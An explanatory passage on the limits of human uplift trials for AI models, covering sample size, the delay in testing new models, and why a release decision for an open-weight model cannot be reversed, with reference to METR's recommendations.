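Trials as small as Active Site's would often miss such changes. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from 6.6%. Adding another AI model to a trial costs little, according to METR, but dividing the same participants among more models weakens each comparison. Measuring progress on individual steps would help, because more people complete those than the whole procedure.

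A trial can't include models that don't exist yet, so even with two trials a year, a new model may be on sale for months before anyone tests it with beginners. Asking experts in advance about several possible results, as Parry and colleagues did, saves time once a trial is finished, but doesn't show which result a future model would produce. To estimate that, the modeler has to extrapolate from benchmarks and earlier trials, and should widen the range of the estimate as the last trial gets older.

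METR accepts this limit and recommends the approach only when a developer can reverse a decision and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than expected, but it can do so quickly only if it has already built and tested the stricter ones, which can take months. A developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded, so a trial that finishes after release comes too late. Experts would have to estimate the risk before release, including what people might do with the model once better tools are available.
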